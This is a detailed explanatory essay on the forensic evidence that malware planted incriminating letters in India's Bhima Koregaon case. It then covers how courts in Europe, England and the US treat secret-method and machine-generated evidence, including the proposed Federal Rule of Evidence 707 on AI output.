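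On 17 April police searched the homes of Rona Wilson, a prisoners' rights activist in Delhi, and Surendra Gadling, a criminal lawyer from Nagpur. They arrested both men on 6 June, along with an academic and two other activists. The number of accused later rose to sixteen, and in January 2020 the National Investigation Agency (NIA), India's federal counter-terrorism police, took over the case.

Soon after the first arrests, the police announced that Wilson's laptop contained a plan to assassinate Prime Minister Narendra Modi. The file, "Ltr_1804_to_CC.pdf", is a letter to a "comrade Prakash" in which Wilson supposedly asked for 80 million rupees a year for rifles and 400,000 rounds of ammunition. He supposedly also suggested ending Modi's rule with an attack like the one that killed the former prime minister Rajiv Gandhi.

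The Wire counted 13 such letters from the two men's computers. The letters also implicated other people, including the lawyer Sudha Bharadwaj, the academic Anand Teltumbde and the poet Varavara Rao, although the police had not found the letters on their devices. If the letters were planted, the case against these people would be weakened as much as the case against Wilson.

### How the intruder got in

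*Report I* (Spencer, 2021) traces the infection of Wilson's computer to 13 June 2016. From 15:07 that day, somebody using Rao's email account sent Wilson a series of messages repeatedly urging him to open a document. The link to it appeared to lead to Dropbox, a file-sharing service, but led to the intruder's server. By 18:18 Wilson had replied that he had managed to open the document, which was a decoy. At 19:14 a program called NetWire connected from his computer to the intruder's server for the first time.

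NetWire is a remote-access trojan, a program that lets someone secretly control a computer from a distance. Anyone could buy it, for $10 according to The Wire. It can copy files to and from the computer and record what the user types. Spencer's firm wrote tools to find and decrypt these recordings, and recovered complete or partial logs from 57 days between late 2016 and the day of the seizure. The logs recorded Wilson browsing the web, entering passwords, writing emails and editing documents. The intruder also copied his files to the server, including files from USB sticks he plugged in.

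The 57 days of logs are strong evidence of surveillance, but they record what Wilson did, not how the letters reached his disk. To work that out, Spencer mainly used the numbered logs that Windows keeps of changes to a disk, as he had in Turkey.

Just after midnight on 3 November 2016, the intruder created a folder called "kbackup" and half an hour later renamed it "Rbackup". That afternoon the intruder marked it as hidden, so that Windows would not normally display it. The ten letters most important to the prosecution were added to the folder between 29 March 2017 and 6 April 2018, the last of them 11 days before the police arrived. The assassination letter was added at 00:13 on 20 April 2017, during a session of about two minutes.

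For nine of the ten letters, the intruder sent a compressed archive and a small program to unpack it, extracted the letter, and then deleted both. The unpacking program came from WinRAR 4.20, but Wilson had version 3.70.

Some of the letters Wilson had supposedly written were PDFs made with Word 2010 or 2013. Spencer found no sign that Wilson's computer had ever had a version later than Word 2007. This resembles the traces of Office 2007 in the Turkish files, but it is much weaker evidence, because Wilson could have used a borrowed, newer computer. It also has no bearing on the letters he had supposedly received.

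### The command of 11 January 2018

The most detailed record of a delivery came from Wilson's own antivirus software, Quick Heal. It kept about a week of data on which programs had run and which program had started each one. Spencer recovered older data from deleted parts of the disk and from the file in which Windows saves its memory when it hibernates. Spencer (2021), in *Report II*, used these remnants to reconstruct eight minutes of the morning of 11 January 2018:

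| Process number | Started by | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 3220 | Automatic start at login | NetWire runs under the name "hpffront.exe" |
| 4872 | 3220 | A command prompt opens |
| 4372 | 4872 | A command to unpack an archive, without quotation marks around its name |
| 7192 | 4872 | The same command, with quotation marks |
| 6872 | 4872 | A second archive, which yields three PDFs |
| 2328 | 4872 | A third archive, which yields "mohila meeting jan.pdf" |

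The first archive's name contains a space, so without quotation marks the unpacking program would treat it as two names and fail to find the file. Somebody evidently left the quotation marks out, noticed the mistake and typed the command again. The slip suggests that a person, not an automatic script, was entering the commands.

The second column, which lists the parent program, matters even more because it shows who was typing the commands. If Wilson had opened the command prompt from his desktop, the record would normally list the Windows desktop program as its parent, but it lists NetWire. The unpacking program was again the one from WinRAR 4.20, this time renamed "Adobe.exe". The last document was supposedly the minutes of a women's meeting and mentioned training guerrillas to use booby traps.

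Spencer gives the login time as 11:34 a.m. in India, but The Arunachal Times reported it as 5:04 p.m. The difference is five and a half hours, India's offset from UTC, so someone apparently converted a time that was already local as if it were UTC. The error does not affect the finding, but a lawyer who compared the newspaper's time with Wilson's movements that day could have drawn the wrong conclusion.

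The defence had asked Spencer about 24 further files, including this one. He connected 22 of them to the intruder. The other two were archives in a video program's folder. He called them suspicious and found no sign that anyone had used them legitimately, but he did not say that NetWire had delivered them.

The antivirus record directly covers only one of the disputed documents. For the assassination letter, Spencer relied on the disk's logs, the timing of the intruder's sessions and the distinctive way NetWire writes data to a disk. He described part of this modelling as new, which makes it more important for other examiners to repeat it. He wrote that any competent examiner could do so with images of the laptop's disk and a USB stick.

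### A file on the computer, and a person who knows of it

Prosecutors usually connect a file to a computer's owner by showing that the owner wrote, opened or moved it. Spencer found no evidence that anyone had opened any of the ten letters on Wilson's computer, or the folder that held them.

One of his tests used object identifiers, which Windows attaches to files so it can find them after someone moves or renames them. Windows normally adds one when a program creates a document or a user first opens it. None of the ten letters had an identifier.

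The word "normally" leaves some room for doubt, and both legitimate users and the intruder had run programs that erase traces. Wilson might also have read copies of the letters on another device. But it would be strange for a conspirator who had been writing and receiving these letters for a year to have opened none of them on his own laptop.

On 14 March 2018 the intruder copied nine of the ten letters to a USB stick plugged into Wilson's computer, and about six hours later moved them deeper, into one of several dummy folders. Police also seized the stick. An examiner who saw only the file list might have concluded that Wilson had backed up his own secret correspondence. The intruder had also copied some of Wilson's genuine files into the hidden folder, which Spencer thought would help disguise the forged ones.

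In Gadling's case, a legitimate user moved the letters. On 7 December 2017, somebody moved an ordinary backup folder to the desktop of a user account on his computer. Spencer (2021), in *Report III*, found that the incriminating documents were in a hidden folder two levels down and had moved with it. The disk would record a deliberate act by a user who probably didn't know the documents existed.

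The finding that an intruder delivered the letters doesn't prove that their content is false, because the intruder could have stolen a genuine Maoist letter elsewhere and copied it to Wilson's computer. But the letters were valuable as evidence against Wilson mainly because they were on his computer, and they lose most of that value if an outsider put them there.

### The same letters on two computers

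Gadling received three emails carrying the same malware in February 2016, and he ran it on the 29th. The intruder had access for 20 months, until somebody reinstalled Windows on 2 November 2017. Spencer recovered partial NetWire logs from 55 days in that period. He found that NetWire had delivered the 14 documents most important to the case, and he again found no sign that anyone had opened them. The documents survived the reinstallation because they were on another part of the disk.

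Judging by their names and descriptions, at least three documents on Gadling's computer seem to match ones on Wilson's. One of them, supposedly Gadling's report to Prakash about transferring money, reached Gadling's computer at 14:45 on 5 May 2017 and Wilson's at 21:31 the same day. A single intruder planted both copies. An investigator who found the same letter on the computers of two alleged conspirators could take it as corroboration, and an analyst or AI system that counted the copies as two sources would make the same mistake.

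The logs for 22 July 2017 provide especially clear evidence, beyond the intrusions' similar aims, that they had a common origin. The intruder unpacked the same document about the party's finances on Wilson's computer at 13:29 and on Gadling's at 13:46, then deleted Wilson's copy at 13:50. The NetWire programs on the two computers were also set to contact the same server through the same port.

Arsenal later examined the computer of Stan Swamy, a Jesuit priest who worked for tribal rights and was also among the sixteen accused. Swamy went to prison in October 2020 and died in custody in July 2021, aged 84, after contracting COVID-19. According to The Leaflet, an Indian legal website, Arsenal found that an intruder had compromised his computer in three campaigns, from 19 October 2014 until the police seized it on 12 June 2019. Scroll's *Bhima Koregaon* reports that the intruder copied more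 than 24,000 files and folders from it and, from July 2017, planted documents in a hidden folder.

The Washington Post consulted two experts who also judged the Swamy analysis sound, according to The Quint. This is useful support, but reviewing a report mainly tests its reasoning, while repeating the analysis on the disk image can also catch errors in the data.

### What a hash at the door would have proved

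Even perfect custody of Wilson's laptop would have preserved the planted assassination letter, because the intruder had put it there a year before the seizure. Suppose the Pune police had photographed the laptop at six in the morning on 17 April 2018, made an image on the spot, given Wilson a printed copy of the hash and sealed the machine in a bag. If they had never broken the seal and every later hash had matched, the letter would still have been on the disk.

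It would also have preserved the evidence that files were planted. The deleted archives, the antivirus data and the NetWire logs were on the same disk as the letters, and any use of the laptop after the seizure could have overwritten some of them. Careful custody therefore protects the owner as well as the prosecution, even when an intruder tampered with the disk before it was seized.

The images Spencer received have MD5 hashes dated 8 October 2018 for the disk of Wilson's laptop and 10 October for the USB stick, almost six months after the seizure. The image of Gadling's disk dates from 24 October. Spencer's reports mention no hash from the day of the raids. The police were describing the assassination letter in June, so they must have had some way to read Wilson's files before October.

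A hash taken on 17 April that matched the later one would have ruled out any change to the disk between the two, including by the police. The missing hash could be important to a defendant who accuses the police of adding a file at the station. It matters less to Spencer's main finding, because the disk's logs place the deliveries before the seizure, while the intruder was connected.

The police did share the October hashes, which helps the defence a good deal. The defence sent the images through the American Bar Association, and Spencer told The Wire that the hashes calculated when the images were made matched those his firm calculated on receipt. So the defence could not have added the NetWire traces after October without changing the hash. The known weaknesses of MD5 do not give anyone a practical way to alter an existing image and keep its hash. Before October the police held the devices,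 and they had no obvious reason to invent evidence that would clear the accused.

### The agency's reply and the clean scan

The NIA rejected the first report almost immediately. Its spokeswoman told The Washington Post in February 2021 that the authorities' forensic analysis had found no malware on Wilson's laptop, and that there was substantial documentary and oral evidence against the accused. In the Bombay High Court, the agency argued that Wilson could not rely on a report from outside the prosecution's file, and that disputes of fact should wait for the trial.

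Swami (2021), in *Bhima Koregaon hacking allegations*, expected the police laboratory to contest Arsenal's findings and called such disputes normal in a criminal trial. But Arsenal's result and the laboratory's do not carry equal weight, even if their examiners were equally skilled.

A malware scan usually compares the files on a disk with a list of known malicious programs. It can miss a program if the list is out of date, if someone deleted the program before the seizure, or if the scanner skipped deleted space and saved memory. On Wilson's computer, the intruder had also put NetWire inside wrappers, programs that hide another program and load it into memory. A clean result therefore means only that one tool, using one list, found no match in the places it searched.

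If the antivirus data show NetWire starting a command prompt that unpacked a document, a scanner's failure to recognise NetWire does not make it less likely that this happened. To refute the finding, the laboratory would have to show that the data were false or that Spencer had misread them.

This dispute should be easy to settle, because Spencer listed the exact locations and hashes of several malicious files. He found five copies of NetWire: two among the ordinary files on the disk (one of them at "\xampp\xmpp_Signed.exe"), two that the Quick Heal antivirus software had quarantined, and one in the saved memory. The laboratory could check each location in its own image and compare the hashes. Finding the files would show that its scan had missed them, but if they were missing from an image with the same overall hash, Spencer's report would be wrong.

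A clean scan would carry more weight if the laboratory named the tool, its version and the parts of the disk it searched, and showed that the tool could detect this version of NetWire. An infection alone doesn't prove that files were planted, as the Odatv case showed. In the Bhima Koregaon case, the evidence that NetWire delivered the letters comes from logs of those deliveries.

The Caravan, an Indian magazine, also found NetWire on a copy of Wilson's disk and reported the infection in 2020, according to The Polis Project's *Reference Material*. The magazine's examination came before Arsenal's, but the two were not wholly independent, because Spencer knew of the magazine's work and agreed with several of its conclusions.

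### Who controlled the malware

In 2022 SentinelLabs, the research arm of the US security company SentinelOne, named the intruder ModifiedElephant. Its report, *ModifiedElephant APT and a Decade of Fabricating Evidence*, connects the attacks on the Bhima Koregaon defendants to a campaign that had been running since at least 2012. The researchers identified hundreds of targeted groups and individuals, mostly activists, lawyers, journalists and academics in India. They linked the attacks through shared servers, emails and malware. The tools were cheap and unsophisticated, and some of the early programs for recording keystrokes were so badly made that they no longer worked.

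SentinelLabs did not identify the people responsible. It wrote that the activity "aligns sharply with Indian state interests" and that the attacks correlated with arrests in politically charged cases. This is suggestive, but a government, a contractor or a private group hoping to please the authorities could have had the same interests. The Wire noted that Spencer had not attributed the attack to anyone either.

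The timing of the intrusions is also suspicious. Somebody last modified the hidden folder on Wilson's computer at 16:50 on 16 April 2018, and the police arrived at six the next morning. On Swamy's computer, Arsenal found that the intruder had tried to clean up traces of the intrusion on 11 June 2019, the day before the police seized it. One such coincidence would mean little, since the intruder had been active for years. But a clean-up the day before a raid is harder to explain unless someone had warned the intruder, though the timing doesn't show who.

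Wired published the most direct evidence against the police in June 2022. It reported that somebody had added a recovery email address and phone number to the hacked email accounts of Wilson, Rao and a third defendant, Hany Babu. Anyone who controlled the recovery address and number could regain access if the owner changed the password. The recovery email address contained the full name of a Pune police officer closely involved in the case, and outside researchers connected the phone number to the same officer. Wired also reported logins to the accounts from internet addresses belonging to the ModifiedElephant campaign.

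Part of this could have an innocent explanation, since police who had seized a suspect's devices might have taken over an email account to preserve it. That would not explain the use of the hackers' internet addresses. A hacker who wanted to frame the officer could have entered his details, but would have risked giving him control of the accounts. The main weakness is that the information came from an analyst at an email company that Wired did not name, so outsiders cannot check the underlying records. The information also concerns email accounts in 2018 and 2019, and most of the ten letters had reached Wilson's disk by the end of January 2018. A link between the officer and the hackers would be very damaging to the prosecution, but it would not show that he ordered or knew about the planting.

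Other researchers have considered whether private hackers were involved. In *Did hacker-for-hire mercenary gangs target Bhima Koregaon-16?*, a Times of India extract from her book, the anthropologist Alpa Shah asks whether the Pune police, a government unit or the NIA was behind the intrusions. She gathered that hacking on this scale for so many years would take a full-time team. Hired hackers would explain the resources, but somebody would still have had to pay them.

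Analysts also found backups of Wilson's iPhone on the disk image, and SentinelLabs reports that they contained signs of attacks with Pegasus, a separate spyware program, from 2017. Amnesty International analysed the phone records independently. Pegasus's Israeli maker has said that it sells only to government agencies. The attacks therefore make it more likely that some government was interested in Wilson, but they do not connect that government to NetWire, a program anyone could buy.

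The evidence for the intrusion and the planting is therefore much stronger than the evidence for who was responsible. Wilson's lawyers can challenge the letters without identifying the intruder or showing a link to the police, because they only have to raise enough doubt about whether the letters were his.

### Bail without a ruling on the planting

In February 2021 Wilson's lawyers used the first report to ask the Bombay High Court for a court-supervised special investigation. They also wanted the accused released and compensated, according to The Wire. Much of the later litigation was about bail, which is hard to get under India's anti-terrorism law because a judge must refuse it if the accusations appear true at first sight.

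Courts nevertheless granted bail to some of the accused. In July 2023 the Supreme Court released Vernon Gonsalves and Arun Ferreira after deciding that letters found on other people's devices had little value as evidence against them. In January 2025 the High Court granted bail to Wilson and Sudhir Dhawale because they had been in prison since 2018 and their trial was unlikely to finish soon. The lower court had not yet framed charges, the step at which an Indian judge decides what the accused must answer at trial.

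Neither decision settled whether the letters were planted. The Supreme Court could discount them without considering malware, since even a genuine letter between two people may be poor evidence against a third. The High Court could release Wilson because of the delay alone. Such rulings free people sooner than a dispute between experts would, but leave the accusation unresolved.

The NIA later tried to cancel the bail of Gonsalves, Ferreira, Bharadwaj and Rao. Neha Joshi reports in *Bhima Koregaon* that a special court in Mumbai refused on 28 August 2026 because merely attending a gathering with co-accused did not breach their bail conditions. Charul Shah Joshi reports in *NIA Court Rejects Bail Cancellation Plea Against Sudha Bharadwaj, 3 Others* that the judge warned the four to be careful. More than eight years after the first raids, they were still defendants on bail.

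Gadling was meanwhile seeking bail in a separate case about a 2016 arson attack. A third Supreme Court judge withdrew from hearing that request in July 2026 (Bakshi, *Third Supreme Court Judge Recuses From Hearing Surendra Gadling's Bail Plea*, 2026), and the court then listed it for 14 October (Hindustan Times, *2016 arson case*, 2026). Granting him bail would not establish who put the 14 documents on his computer. A trial court would have to hear Spencer and the state laboratory's examiners on the same disk images, and let each side question the other's methods, to settle that.

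## Courts on secret methods and machine-made evidence, 2017 to 2026

Rona Wilson's lawyers could challenge the letters on his laptop because the police gave them images of his disk. Other defendants get much less to examine. A prosecutor may rely on messages that the police collected by a secret method, or on accounts from a computer system whose error records belong to the accuser. In 2011, Colombia's Supreme Court avoided the question of how much a party must be able to test, because it excluded the FARC files over how the state had obtained them. Courts in Europe, England and the United States have had to decide that question more directly.

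### Secret data in two European courts

ByLock was an encrypted messaging app. Turkey's intelligence service obtained data from its servers and concluded that the app was meant for followers of Fethullah Gülen, whom the government blames for the failed coup of July 2016. Turkish courts then treated use of ByLock as almost enough on its own to prove membership of an armed terrorist organisation. In March 2017 a court in Kayseri sentenced a teacher, Yüksel Yalçınkaya, to six years and three months, mainly because his name was on a list of users.

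Yalçınkaya could not examine the server data behind the list. The intelligence service had held the data for months before prosecutors received them in December 2016 and a judge authorised their examination. A hash taken then could not have exposed any earlier change. The lists were also open to doubt for good reason, because in December 2017 Ankara's chief prosecutor announced that other apps had connected 11,480 users' phones to ByLock's servers without their knowledge.

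In *Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights found by 16 votes to 1 that Yalçınkaya's trial had been unfair. It accepted that a state may have reasons to withhold raw data, and that courts may use electronic evidence from an intelligence service. But the Turkish courts had neither explained why he could not have the data nor answered his request for an independent examination. They had to offer enough safeguards to give him a real chance to contest the evidence.

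The court also found, by 11 votes to 6, that Turkey had violated the rule against punishment without law. Turkish judges had almost automatically treated use of the app as proof of the knowledge and intent that the offence requires. Better disclosure would not have fixed this, since even an accurate list of users doesn't show what each user knew. About 8,500 similar applications were pending before the court. In September 2024 a Turkish court retried Yalçınkaya and convicted him again.

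EncroChat sold modified phones for encrypted messaging, and many of its customers were criminals. In spring 2020 French police used its servers to install software on the phones and copy messages from 32,477 users in 122 countries. France treated the workings of the software as a defence secret. German prosecutors obtained the messages of users in Germany. A Berlin court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether this was allowed when nobody outside France could check the data's integrity.

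The Court of Justice ruled on 30 April 2024, in case C-670/22, that a prosecutor could, without going to a judge, request evidence that France already held, if German law allowed such a transfer in a purely domestic case. The secrecy of the method did not block the transfer, because the defence could dispute the data's integrity at trial. But the trial court must disregard a piece of evidence if defendants cannot comment on it effectively and it is likely to have a preponderant influence on the findings of fact.

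That is a firmer consequence than anything in the ByLock judgment, but much depends on the word "effectively". A defendant who can read all his supposed messages can deny writing them or say that "flour" wasn't a code word, but he needs to know something about how the software worked to show that it mixed up two users or lost half a conversation. National judges have to decide whether the first kind of comment is enough. It may well be when the messages match a delivery that police watched, but that conclusion is harder to defend when the messages are the whole case.

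### England's presumption that computers work

English law starts out more generous to the party offering a computer record. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone offering such a record in a criminal trial to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, thought the requirement served little purpose, and Parliament repealed it. Courts went back to an older presumption that a machine was working properly, so anyone who disputes a record must first produce some evidence of a fault.

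The Post Office's accounting system, Horizon, shows how hard that can be. Fujitsu supplied it, and the Post Office began installing it in 1999. When Horizon showed a cash shortfall at a branch, the Post Office held the subpostmaster responsible. It prosecuted about 700 people for theft, false accounting and similar offences, and prosecutions by other authorities brought total convictions to more than 900.

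Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, blamed Horizon for a shortfall of about £74,000. Her defence asked for more of the system's data but did not get all of it. Fujitsu held error logs that might have helped her, and one of its engineers gave evidence for the prosecution. A jury convicted her in 2010, and she went to prison while pregnant.

In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. Fujitsu's staff could also alter branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing, so a shortfall did not show that someone in the branch had entered the figures. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's, and Parliament quashed most of the rest in 2024.

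The presumption only partly caused the convictions. The Court of Appeal put most of the blame on the Post Office, which knew of problems and failed to disclose or investigate them. An honest prosecutor could have avoided many of the convictions under the same law. But the presumption lasts until the defendant finds a fault, so it works badly when the prosecution has the fault reports.

Restoring section 69 would burden prosecutors, who would need proof that the computer behind every till receipt and phone bill was working properly. Marshall and colleagues (2021), in *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence*, suggested disclosure in two stages. A party would first hand over known bugs, error reports and records of how it managed the system, and would have to prove the system reliable only if these raised a real doubt. This would have suited Misra's case if the Post Office had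 disclosed that material honestly.

The Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on the presumption on 21 January 2025 and closed it on 15 April, with the presumption still in force. The ministry proposed to focus on evidence that software generates and to exclude material that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. An AI summary of text messages would be hard to classify under that distinction, because software writes the summary from messages that a phone recorded.

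### How US rules authenticate machine records

US federal courts put the first burden on the party offering the record, but it is a light one. Under Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, that party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the item is what the party claims. The rules most relevant to digital evidence are these:

| Rule | What it covers | What the party offering the evidence provides |
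|---|---|---|
| 901(b)(9) | The result of a process or system | A description of the process and evidence that it gives an accurate result |
| 902(13) | Records that an electronic process or system generates | A qualified person's certificate to the same effect, in place of a live witness |
| 902(14) | Data copied from a device, storage medium or file | A qualified person's certificate that the copy is exact, usually because the hashes match |
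| 702 | An expert's opinion | Proof that the opinion more likely than not meets four tests of reliability |

Rules 902(13) and 902(14), which took effect in December 2017, let a party submit a certificate instead of paying for a technician to travel to court and confirm something nobody disputes. The other side must get notice and a chance to inspect the record and the certificate.

A certificate under Rule 902(14) has the same limits as the matching hashes behind it. Rule 902(13) is easier to misuse, because an "accurate result" sounds like a finding that the computer was right. The rule's official note says that the other side can still object that the certified information is unreliable. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, discusses a similar complaint that Rule 901(b)(9) confuses authentication with reliability, and a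 warning that abolishing the rule could make simple machine records harder to authenticate.

### The proposal for Rule 707

A human expert faces a stricter test under Rule 702, which gives parties an incentive to leave the expert out. If a detective runs a photograph through a facial recognition program and tells the jury that the program matched it to the defendant, Rule 702 does not clearly apply, because the detective isn't giving an expert opinion and may not know how the program works.

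The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, a group of judges, lawyers and officials that drafts rule changes for the federal courts, tried to close this gap with a new Rule 707. Its reporter, the law professor Daniel Capra, told the committee in November 2024 that if a witness would have to pass the reliability test, "then the machine should be subject" to it too, according to Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules*.

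The draft that the committee published in August 2025 applied when a party offered "machine-generated evidence" without an expert, and the evidence would have come under Rule 702 if a witness had given it. The court could then admit it only if it met the four conditions that Rule 702 sets for experts:

1. The evidence will help the judge or jury to understand the case or decide a fact.
2. It is based on sufficient facts or data.
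3. It comes from reliable principles and methods.
4. It reflects a reliable application of those principles and methods to the facts of the case.

The draft exempted the output of simple scientific instruments.

Furman (2026), the committee's chair, gives the main reasons for a rule in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*. An AI system's unreliability may be hidden in the program, where the other side will struggle to find it. The rule against hearsay (second-hand statements) probably doesn't help, because it exists to make people available for cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine a program. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the proposed rule on similar grounds, since AI outputs often serve the same purpose as expert testimony. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that the problem was already occurring,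 especially in criminal cases.

The law professor Jeffrey Bellin thinks the existing rules can handle most AI evidence, including forgeries, but he sees a gap for non-expert witnesses. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) reproduces his example, in which no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty.

### Objections to the first draft

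Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that litigates for free enterprise and limited government, pointed out that the phrase, taken literally, covers a computer printout. That is true of the phrase, but somewhat unfair to the whole sentence it appears in. A shop assistant who reads a till receipt to the jury isn't giving an expert opinion, so Rule 707 would not have applied to the receipt. Lawyers could still have argued about the boundary in case after case, and LexVisio (2026) lists excessive side litigation among the critics' fears. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, suggested the narrower phrase "computer-generated conclusions".

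In *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation also argued that the rule would defeat its drafters' purpose by encouraging parties to offer unreliable evidence. A rule covering AI evidence offered without an expert could look like permission to omit the expert. Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

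Roth is right that the draft would have added a hurdle where there often isn't one. But some lawyers who would never have risked offering AI output alone might have tried it once a rule set out how to do it. The wording doesn't show which effect would be larger. The committee's later changes suggest that it took the risk seriously.

The NACDL (2026), the national association of criminal defence lawyers, shared the committee's concern but asked it to pause, because the technology was changing quickly and the rule could affect people's liberty. According to testimony in the hearing packet of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), judges should not have to adapt the vocabulary of human experts to models and algorithms. Standards written specially for machines might fit better, but Furman notes that different rules would then apply to the same AI output depending on whether an expert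 presented it.

### From publication to the 2026 delay

According to the US law firm Proskauer, the advisory committee had voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish the draft, with the Justice Department dissenting, and its parent body, the Standing Committee, approved publication in June. The public comment period ran from 15 August 2025 to 16 February 2026. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) counted more than 70 comments and took testimony at two hearings.

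The committee considered several redrafts on 7 May 2026. The version it preferred replaces "machine-generated evidence" with "artificial intelligence" and keeps the four conditions. It adds that the party offering the evidence must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, though in exceptional circumstances the court may accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The party must also give the other side reasonable notice.

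Requiring an expert answers much of the foundation's second objection, but the expert could persuade the judge at a pretrial hearing and then never appear before the jury. Jurors would see the output without hearing anyone answer questions about it. The draft's explanatory note acknowledges this concern and suggests that judges warn jurors not to assume evidence is reliable "simply because it was produced by a machine".

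The new definition may also leave out chatbot summaries. The draft borrows it from a 2020 statute, which covers systems that make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". A summary of a phone's contents isn't obviously any of these, so a lawyer who wanted to avoid the rule could argue that the definition doesn't cover it, although the note also mentions drawing inferences from data.

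The committee agreed that it would have to publish the revised draft again before going further, but decided not to propose that yet. It wanted experts to examine the text in the autumn and help it decide whether a rule was necessary. The Standing Committee, formally the Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure (2026), met on 3 and 4 June. It had no draft to approve, because Furman had listed Rule 707 only for information. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years.

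Meanwhile, judges are deciding for themselves. According to the law firm Baker Botts, Judge Leonie Brinkema said on 8 June 2026 that the Alexandria division of the federal court in Virginia did not plan to issue standing orders on AI.

### The October meeting

The committee met in Boston on 15 October 2026 and began with a panel on deepfakes, which are convincing fakes made with AI. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the panel. Shira Anderson, policy counsel at OpenAI, said she did not believe any scientific method would be able to detect AI images in the future. Devin Norder of Meta said people could not tell media made by recent models from real media. Brinsa, a consultant, treats these remarks as an honest prediction from people who know the technology, but not as proof.

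The panel concerned a separate draft, Rule 901(c). Under it, a party claiming that generative AI had fabricated an item would first have to produce enough evidence to support that finding. The side offering the item would then have to show that it was more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than Rule 901 usually sets. Capra has proposed a list of facts that could support the challenge, including inconsistent timestamps, missing metadata and gaps in the chain of custody.

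There is little evidence of need. The Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, surveyed federal judges in January 2026. Only 15 of the 931 who replied had seen a party challenge a photograph, video or recording as a deepfake, though that figure can't include fakes that nobody noticed. In one Texas case, an informant gave the government fabricated recordings that led to an indictment. The committee learned of the case only because a judge mentioned it in the survey, and nobody has established that AI made the recordings.

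The draft's trigger is also narrow for a rule about fabrication. It would not cover forgeries made without generative AI, such as the Turkish coup plans. Defendants in such cases would still have to rely on the ordinary rules, even if their evidence of forgery was much stronger than a few glitches in a video.

The October meeting seems to have left both drafts unfinished. The next day, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reported that judges were still considering the changes. On 20 October, Brinsa called Rule 901(c) a working draft that the committee had not approved, and reported no decision on Rule 707. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

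### How well language models do forensic work

Police began using AI on phones without waiting for the rule. In February 2025 the news website 404 Media reported that Cellebrite, an Israeli company whose tools police use to extract data from phones, had added AI that summarises chat threads. Such summaries are attractive because a phone can hold more messages than a detective could read in a month.

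*DFIR-Metric* (Cherif, Bisztray and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 language models on forensic work, using 700 multiple-choice questions, 150 multi-step puzzles, and 500 practical cases based on NIST's tests of forensic tools. The best models answered roughly nine in ten of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but accuracy on some of the practical work was so close to zero that the researchers devised a separate score for how far a model had understood the task.

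Sharma and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, ForensicLLM, on forensic research papers and asked it questions about them. It attributed its answers to the correct source 86.6% of the time. At a similar rate, about one citation in seven in a police summary would point to the wrong message or to none. But finding the right research paper is a different task from finding the right text message, so the figure is only a rough warning.

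In *ChatGPT, Llama, can you write my report?*, Michelet and Breitinger (2024) tested models on writing sections of forensic reports. They concluded that the models could help examiners who thoroughly proofread and corrected the text, but could not replace them.

All these tests used models that are now at least a year old, and current ones are far more capable. A defence lawyer can't assume that the old error rates apply to a tool in use in December 2026, and a prosecutor can't assume that the errors have gone. The tests also didn't measure how often a tool leaves out a message that would change the reader's mind, which is the most important measurement for a phone summary.

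### The four conditions and a seized phone

Suppose police seize a phone with 42,000 messages. A detective asks an AI tool for a summary and gets 50 sentences. One says, "The owner agreed to deliver weapons to Uncle on Friday." The underlying messages are "Uncle wants the tools Friday" and the owner's reply, "ok will see". The prosecutor wants the detective to read the summary to the jury without calling an expert.

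Under the revised Rule 707, the judge would first ask whether the summary would be expert testimony if a person gave it. Reading the two messages aloud takes no expertise, but US courts often treat an officer who explains criminals' code words as an expert, and the summary has turned "tools" into "weapons" and "will see" into an agreement. Some of the 50 sentences may therefore come under the rule, while others only repeat what the messages say. The prosecutor might try to avoid the problem with Rule 1006, which lets a party summarise records that are too long to examine in court, provided the other side can see the originals. But that rule covers what the records contain, so it is a poor basis for guessing what "tools" means.

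A summary of 42,000 messages could help the jury by saving weeks. The sentence about Uncle helps much less, since jurors could read the two messages in a few seconds and decide for themselves what "will see" means.

To decide whether the tool had *sufficient facts or data*, the judge would need to know what it read. It may have skipped voice messages, deleted chats or an app it couldn't open. If Uncle had sent a photograph of a box of spanners and the tool read only text, the summary would have missed the best evidence of what "tools" meant.

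To show reliable principles and methods, the prosecutor would need tests on similar material, such as slang in the same language, preferably run by someone other than the seller. Even a good result might not be enough. If 2% of the tool's sentences are wrong and the errors are independent, a 50-sentence summary has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.98^50) of containing at least one error, though a judge told only that the tool was "98% accurate" might expect none.

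*Reliable application.* A tool that does well in tests can still fail on this phone, so somebody has to compare each sentence of its output with the messages behind it. The examiner also needs the exact version of the tool, the detective's request and any earlier drafts. If the detective asked for "evidence of arms dealing", that could explain why spanners became weapons. The draft note covers what records the system keeps, what it deletes and whether anyone can reproduce the output. An October 2026 session for public defenders, listed by their national association (NAPD, 2026), advised lawyers who receive an AI-assisted police report to demand its drafts, versions, prompts and logs.

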